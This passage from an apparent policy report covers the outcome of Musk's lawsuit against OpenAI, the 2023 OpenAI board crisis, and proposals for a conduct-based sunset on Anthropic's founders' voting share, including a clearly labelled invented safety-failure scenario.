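| Microsoft | $13.30 billion | $25.06 billion |
| Total | $78.80 billion | $134.49 billion |

News reports gave several other totals, including $150 billion in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) and more than $180 billion in Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late*. The range of about $79 billion to $134 billion is preferable because it comes from Musk's own filing and expert. He also sought punitive damages beyond that range.

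The OpenAI part alone was about 1,700 to 2,900 times what Musk had donated. OpenAI's old structure capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so the theory would have paid a donor far more than those investors could receive. It would also have taken the money from the charity, since Wazzan had testified that the nonprofit made all of the OpenAI gains he calculated.

Three weeks before trial Musk changed course. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, named no sum and renounced any personal benefit. He now wanted the judge to:

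- hold OpenAI permanently to its founding commitments, with the court supervising future product releases and fundraising that affected them
- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit company
- make the two men give the charity their equity and other personal gains
- return all other improper gains, including Microsoft's, to the charity
- unwind the October 2025 restructuring

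OpenAI (2026) called this an ambush. It argued that asking for money to be returned to the nonprofit was a claim on the nonprofit's behalf, which the judge had already said Musk couldn't bring. It added that supervising every release and financing would never end and would displace the two attorneys general. The first argument points to a problem for donors who sue, since they look like investors if they ask for money personally but may lack the right to sue if they ask for it on the charity's behalf.

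Unwinding the restructuring could also have removed some protections, because the attorneys general's conditions might not have survived a return to the old structure.

### The finding that Musk sued too late

The jurors took less than two hours to reach a unanimous verdict. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), they stopped at the first question on the form, whether Musk had sued in time. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the trust claim. The verdict interrupted Wazzan an hour into his testimony about remedies, and the judge never had to decide how much of Musk's list to grant.

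Musk had three years to sue over the trust and two years to sue over unjust enrichment. Each period began when he discovered the wrong or had reason to. Counting back from his filing dates gives the cut-offs reported in International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Microsoft's cut-off is later than the one for the trust claim because Musk didn't add Microsoft to the suit until November 2024.

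| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2017 | Musk begins to suspect that his co-founders are misleading him, and stops his quarterly gifts |
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for a for-profit company |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the company, and Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment, and writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
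| August 2021 | Cut-off for the trust claim |
| November 2021 | Cut-off for the claim against Microsoft |
| August 2022 | Cut-off for unjust enrichment |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| August 2024 | Musk sues in federal court |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he couldn't have seen how far it had gone until the $10 billion Microsoft deal in 2023. His argument had some merit. Nothing suggested that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was or that the nonprofit had handed over nearly all its assets. In 2019 Altman had written to him that investors "should never expect a profit". The 2023 deal let Microsoft receive up to $60 billion, a limit that would rise by 20% a year from 2025 and exceed $370 billion after ten increases.

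The judge thought the argument reasonable enough to put to a jury, and had twice refused to dismiss the case as late. But a person who has reason to suspect a wrong is expected to investigate, and Musk had written in 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026) explains that the jurors believed he had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before suing. The verdict therefore doesn't mean they thought OpenAI had done nothing wrong. Musk called it a "calendar technicality", but William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, insisted that it was a substantive decision because Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor.

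### What this means for a slow departure

A company that changes in small public steps is hard to sue at the right time. Had Musk sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still controlled everything and that investors' profits were capped. By the time the change was unmistakable, he had known about the early steps for too long. A case built on a long run of amendments has the same problem, because the first amendments may be too old to sue over once the pattern is clear. A court can usually still consider them as background to a newer one.

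The verdict is less discouraging for people who knew less than Musk. He had sat on the board, received the draft terms and employed someone who later became an OpenAI director. An ordinary donor could more plausibly claim to have discovered the change late, though OpenAI's public announcement in 2019 would count against them too.

Critics can also challenge the latest step on its own, because a new breach can start a new limitations period. The October 2025 restructuring was well within any time limit, but Musk never amended his complaint to challenge it. According to OpenAI, his own expert on nonprofits testified that his concern was with "earlier" restructurings. Musk then made unwinding the 2025 deal his most fundamental demand, although his case was mostly about events from 2017 to 2023.

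California's attorney general has more time to sue, with a ten-year limit for cases over charitable assets. Bonta could in principle still challenge OpenAI's steps in 2019, although he would have to explain why he agreed not to oppose the restructuring they led to.

Anthropic has no donors who could bring a claim like Musk's. Its stockholders would face a similar time limit, because Delaware's Court of Chancery generally applies a three-year limit to claims that directors breached their duties. A stockholder who owned shares in February 2026 would probably have until February 2029 to sue over the dropped commitment to pause. Because the change was public, they couldn't easily claim to have discovered it later.

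### The written judgment and the appeal

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims orally and promised a short written ruling. Federal rules require one because a judge who uses an advisory jury must make her own findings of fact. On the day of the verdict, Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. In the summer of 2026, International Business Times still described that appeal as a promise. It also reported that a Ninth Circuit appeal was under way, but that appeal is xAI's, in a separate trade secrets case.

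Some delay would be normal because a party usually can't appeal until the trial court has resolved every claim. Gonzalez Rogers had postponed the antitrust and advertising claims, along with OpenAI's counterclaims, but she could let the appeal on the trust claim go ahead first.

Musk's chances on appeal look poor, because appeal courts rarely overturn a finding of fact and the judge said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this one. He would do better to argue that she gave the jury the wrong legal test for when the time limit for suing starts to run if a change is gradual. Winning on that point would probably lead to a new trial, where OpenAI could again dispute that his emails created a trust.

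## Choosing between removing, replacing and repairing a protection

If Musk had won his lawsuit, the judge would have had to decide who should control OpenAI in place of the people he accused. Anyone who proves that a company departed from its mission and finds a legal way to remove a protection faces the same problem, because removing it gives its power to someone else.

| Protection removed | Who gains control | What still ties the company to its mission |
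| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's founders' share | Class A holders. The founders would have about 22% of the vote, buyers in the public offering about 13%, and earlier investors and staff the rest | The trust's power to elect most directors, and PBC status |
| Anthropic's trust | The founders while their share lasts, since it would presumably decide every board seat, and Class A holders after that | PBC status, which the founders could vote to end |
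| Both | Class A holders | PBC status, until a majority votes to end it |
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | The PBC's owners. In October 2025 Microsoft had 27%, the Foundation 26%, and other investors and staff 47% | PBC status and the mission-only rule on safety, unless the owners amend them |

Ending the founders' share would weaken the founders less than it seems. They would probably still be the largest voting bloc, and could win a general vote with the support of about 36% of the other Class A stock. But their voting power could shrink if Amazon and Google sell their nonvoting stock, which becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, as Lichtenberg explains.

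### Whether control should depend on conduct

The argument for making control depend on conduct and the argument for implied conditions both rest on the idea that founders owe stewardship in return for control. Founders who intend to provide that stewardship lose little by accepting a written condition.

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that even if a founder's control of an ordinary company is valuable when the company goes public, its value can disappear over time. They would end that control after ten or fifteen years unless stockholders unaffiliated with the founder voted to extend it. Nobody would have to prove misconduct, which is a great advantage because a departure from a mission is hard to prove. But their rule leaves the decision to investors, who may not mind if an AI company neglects safety.

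Opponents of any conduct condition worry about who would use it. Control of a company worth more than $1 trillion is valuable enough to tempt people to invent an accusation. Founders are also most exposed when they are doing what they promised, since delaying a model angers investors and refusing a military use angers the government. Anthropic has recently done both. A condition could also make the company less open. Admitting a missed test in a public report has little consequence for Anthropic today, but if it could lead to the founders losing control, lawyers would examine every sentence before publication. This objection is serious, and it is strongest when the accuser would receive the power the founders lost.

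Others oppose this kind of insulation altogether because nobody can hold the insulated people to account. Fried and Reiter make that objection about guardians. It also applies to founders, whose special votes let them ignore investors who have noticed a real problem. According to The Straits Times, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after resisting stockholders' proposals on the subject for years.

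Meta's investors were right to worry, but investors are less dependable when the harm falls on other people. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title from a theory by Luigi Zingales and Oliver Hart, who later signed the November 2026 statement against Anthropic. In the theory, a bidder offers a high price for a company and plans to raise profits by polluting. A stockholder who dislikes pollution may still sell, because one small holding won't decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore adopt the polluting strategy before a bidder appears. The same reasoning applies to raising profits by skipping safety tests, which is a good reason not to rely on public stockholders.

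Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, would leave catastrophic risks to governments in the long run. In a 2023 article that Board Agenda reported, he argued that once AI became uncontrollable it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". Fried and Reiter point out that rivals without guardians will rush to take up the profitable projects that a guarded company abandons, whereas a law can bind every company. Tallarita accepts that good corporate governance can help during the transition to public regulation. He has also said that state attorneys general are often too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits adequately. The conditions that two attorneys general set for OpenAI are a working example of a mixed approach, in which officials can go to court but the company's own guardians make the daily decisions.

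Regulators are best placed to prevent a catastrophe, but they don't decide who votes Anthropic's founders' share. Making the right to vote that share depend on a narrow conduct condition is defensible if the accuser, the judge and whoever receives the voting power are different people.

### Research on sunsets

Most of the research concerns sunsets that protect investors. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large funds, asked Nasdaq to require companies with unequal voting rights to adopt a sunset of no more than seven years, which minority stockholders could extend by up to seven more. R Street Institute's *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* (2019) called the proposal "extremely unwise", partly because a fixed date can end a founder's control while it is still useful.

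A fixed end date suits a safety mission badly. Under a seven-year rule, Anthropic's founders would keep control until November 2033 and then lose it, regardless of how they had behaved. Fisch and Solomon (2019), in *The Problem of Sunsets*, also object that time limits are arbitrary and create moral hazard by encouraging bad behavior. For example, founders who know when their control will end may use it for their own benefit while they can. Fisch and Solomon think compulsory sunsets let policymakers avoid the harder question of how much stockholders' votes should matter.

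Some companies instead tie the sunset to an event, such as a founder's death or departure. Winden's *Sunrise, Sunset* presents what he describes as the first empirical analysis of the terms on which dual-class structures begin and end. Later work suggests that an event-based sunset is better than none. *Riding off into the Sunset*, a study of recent US listings, finds that companies with unequal votes and a sunset did better after going public than companies with equal votes or with no sunset. The advantage was largest where founders lost control on becoming incapacitated. Anthropic's sunset is also tied to an event, since it depends on how many founders remain.

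Strong companies may simply be better able to demand special voting rights. Jay Ritter's figures, cited by Lichtenberg, show that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. *Riding off into the Sunset* tries to separate the effect of the share structure from the tendency of stronger companies to adopt it. It uses founders' cultural traits and their choice of Silicon Valley law firm, which should affect the share structure but not performance. The method is only partly convincing, because a founder's culture could easily affect how they run a company.

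None of this tests a sunset that depends on conduct. The performance studies also measure returns to investors, so a company that skipped safety tests and suffered no consequences would count as a success.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

The OpenAI board fired Sam Altman, but he was back as CEO in less than five days. This is the best evidence of how formal power can fail when it is used.

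The board had six members: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. At noon on Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outside directors, without Brockman, told Altman on a video call that he was fired. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit company, had only a few minutes' warning.

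Over the weekend, Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's senior managers pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty couldn't be to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On Sunday the board appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that it stood by its decision. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI team.

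On Monday 20 November, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman and now publicly regretted it. Late on 21 November, California time, the directors gave in. Only D'Angelo kept his seat. Two new directors joined him, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, eventually left to start competing companies.

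*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the result to "superstakeholders", its name for employees and suppliers with large equity stakes. OpenAI's staff had expected to sell some of their shares, but the dismissal put that sale at risk. Buyers were pulling out, and some investors considered valuing their stakes at zero. The sale closed in February 2024, after Altman's return, at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Altman had once said that losing Microsoft's servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed".

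Money may not fully explain the staff revolt. The directors gave staff little reason for dismissing Altman, and people who admired him might have rebelled even without equity. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, notes that the causes remain contested and that an independent review found a breakdown in trust. The crisis is therefore weaker evidence of how staff would respond to a board that could point to a documented safety breach. It does show that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power if the staff can rebuild the company elsewhere. California doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining competitors, so an AI company there can't use them to remove this risk.

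During the crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same thing could happen there, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't, TIME reported. That reassured investors who feared a sudden dismissal, but it didn't address the staff's leverage. Anthropic's employees also own stock, and Amazon and Google supply its computing power and hold large stakes in it. A removal procedure is more likely to survive a revolt if it takes away votes without dismissing anyone and if neutral people publish the reasons.

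### A model conduct-based sunset

A conduct-based sunset ends a special voting right when its holders do something specified in advance. Delaware law allows this if the certificate of incorporation spells it out. The following version would fit Anthropic's founders' share.

The certificate would list three triggering events:

- The company releases a model without a safety test that its published policy requires.
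- Executives knowingly give the trustees or a regulator false information about a safety test.
- The company releases a model after its board has ordered a halt.

All three events leave documents, so nobody has to define responsible development. The relevant policy would be the one in force a year before the release, unless the trustees had approved a later change, so management couldn't delete a test just before failing it. An event would count only if at least four of the seven founders had approved the conduct or knowingly let it continue, because four founders control the share. To stop founders from avoiding bad news, the board's safety and risk committee would have to report any such event to them and the trustees within a week. At Anthropic that committee consists of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL.

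Three of the five trustees could bring a case, and so could unaffiliated investors who had held 5% of the Class A stock for a year. A panel made up of a retired judge, a safety engineer and an auditor would decide it, and none of them could have a financial interest in the company or its rivals. An arbitration body would choose them from a list that the founders and trustees had agreed on before any dispute. The trustees couldn't serve on the panel, because they would gain power from a finding against the founders.

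Two of the three panelists would have to find "clear and convincing" evidence that the event occurred. This standard is stricter than the usual civil test, which asks whether something is more likely than not, but less strict than the criminal one. A high standard makes sense because a mistaken finding would shift control of the company, whereas the trustees would keep their power over the board if the panel missed a real event.

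The founders would then have 60 days to cure the breach, either by withdrawing the model or by completing and passing the test. During that time, they couldn't use their share to support a merger or an amendment to the certificate. They couldn't cure a lie to the trustees or a second breach within three years.

If the cure failed, the founders would lose their share's votes for three years. On ordinary matters, those votes would follow the Class A vote, as they already do when the founders can't agree. The trustees would cast them on any merger and on any change to the public benefit, PBC status or the trust. After the three years, the founders would regain the votes only if the trustees and a majority of the unaffiliated Class A stock agreed. The suspension wouldn't trigger the staggered board that is due to begin when the founders' share ends, because a staggered board would protect the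 directors in office.

The founders could appeal to the Court of Chancery within 30 days. The court would check whether the panel was independent, followed the procedure and had enough evidence, but wouldn't reconsider the panel's technical judgment. The suspension would continue during the appeal.

Anthropic's founders can veto any change to their share, so they would have to accept this clause voluntarily or under pressure from a regulator. Investors have far more leverage before a company lists its stock, so the next AI developer to go public with a founders' share is a better candidate for the clause.

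### An invented safety failure

Imagine a company with this clause, seven founders and the same distribution of votes as Anthropic. It releases a model without running a required test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Date | Event | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 March 2028 | The founders approve the release | 5 to 2 |
| 13 March | The safety committee reports the missing test | None |
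| 3 April | The trustees bring a case | 4 to 1 |
| 17 April | The arbitration body appoints the panel | None |
| 16 June | The panel finds a breach | 2 to 1 |
| 15 August | The cure period ends. The model has failed the test and is still on sale | None |
| 22 August | The panel finds no cure and suspends the founders' votes | 3 to 0 |
| 20 November | The Court of Chancery rejects the founders' appeal | None |
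| 12 December | Stockholders vote on directors | 62% to 38% |

At the December meeting, investors propose new directors for the three seats that the trust doesn't control. The founders vote their personal stock against the candidates, but 80% of the other Class A stock supports the candidates, giving them 62% of the Class A vote. The suspended votes split the same way, so the candidates win. If the founders had kept the suspended votes, the candidates would have lost by 69% to 31%.

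If an investor persuades the board to propose ending PBC status at the same meeting, the trustees can defeat the proposal with their 50.1% of the vote, even if every Class A share supports it with the other 49.9%. The investors gain influence over management but can't use the safety failure to abandon the mission.

The main weakness of a conduct-based sunset is that it is slow. The founders keep their votes for 169 days after the release, and the model stays on sale throughout. The trustees could act much sooner by replacing the directors they elect, and a regulator might go to court for an emergency order. The sunset mostly works by deterring founders beforehand and by preventing them from outvoting the response afterward.

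### How the design can fail

If the clause had said only that founders lose control when the company "materially departs from its mission", the founders could have argued that an early release kept them ahead of less careful rivals. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its commitment to pause. The engineer on the panel might have accepted that argument and the auditor rejected it, leaving a retired judge to decide what benefits humanity. An investor could also have complained that delaying a useful model betrayed the mission.

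Even if the wording is precise, the panel that judges a breach could be biased. If the board's nominating committee chose the panel, the founders might influence the choice. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of Associated Press reporting, the founders are expected to control that committee at Anthropic, where it already has a say over the seventh director. A similar committee could appoint two consultants who depend on AI companies for work, and they could outvote the third panel member to find no breach. An agreed list of neutral candidates reduces this risk but can't remove it, because most people who understand how advanced models are tested have either worked for a major laboratory or campaigned against one.

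A pretextual claim is more likely to come from investors. Suppose a group with 5% of the Class A stock wants to sell the company to a larger technology firm, and the founders refuse. The group discovers that staff finished one safety test three days late, as happened at Anthropic in its policy's first year. If the clause made any breach of policy a trigger, allowed no cure and canceled the founders' share, the group could use this trivial delay to win control of the sale. Under the model clause, the claim would fail because the company completed the test before release. Even a successful claim wouldn't give the group control of the sale, since the trustees would cast the suspended votes on a merger.

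An opponent might then try to rewrite the clause instead of using it, as Magnum did with Ben & Jerry's term limits. The clause would need its own protection, such as a rule that amending it requires the consent of both the founders and the trustees.

### Repairs that leave control in place

If the trustees failed, replacing them makes more sense than abolishing their power. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so a majority can quickly replace a weak colleague, but this doesn't help if the majority has failed. Deciding that trustees have failed is also difficult, because the trust's purposes include investors' financial interests as well as the mission. Fried and Reiter conclude that the trustees could always choose to put investors first. The OpenAI Foundation's directors can't do this, because the mission is their only goal.

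Replacements can also protect the mission less well than the people they replace. After the 2023 crisis, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, OpenAI replaced safety-focused directors mostly with senior figures from government and the technology industry. Fried and Reiter presume that OpenAI chose them partly because they would behave differently. Anthropic could strengthen its trust without removing anyone. Lichtenberg lists the four trustees in October 2026 as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist. The trustees could give the empty fifth seat to a specialist in AI safety.

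Outside auditors are most useful when nobody can yet prove what happened. Project Syndicate's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* (2025) proposes that independent experts in AI, ethics, environmental science and labor rights audit AI companies that are PBCs. They would check the company's data, its governance and whether it pursues its public benefit. A missing weapons test could be overlooked among dozens of lesser findings in an audit that broad, so a narrower one that covered test results would be better. Anthropic's current outside reviewer checks procedures, not whether the results were safe. In the invented case, an auditor with access to test records could have found the gap before the release. But auditors can't stop a release by themselves, and a company that pays them can choose lenient ones.

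Personal liability, which a PBC would have to write into its certificate, puts pressure on the people who made the decision. It would probably worry an outside director more than a founder with stock worth about $20 billion, most of it already pledged to charity. It could therefore drive away the independent directors a board most needs. Companies also usually insure their directors, which weakens the deterrent.

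Linking pay to safety would also affect employees, who decided the outcome at OpenAI. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests giving staff more shares after three years if the company meets its safety goals, and fewer if accidents happen. Whoever measured safety would control everyone's pay, so the chapter favors an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. Some dangers might also appear long after the shares had been paid out.

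The chapter also describes cheap loans that convert into stock if founders abandon a company's social mission. This is a conduct condition with a financial penalty, and like a sunset, it needs a trigger and someone to decide whether the trigger has been met. At Anthropic, the new stock would reduce the founders' wealth but not their control, because issuing stock cannot dilute the 50.1% vote. An AI company would also struggle to find enough lenders willing to accept low returns for the sake of its mission.
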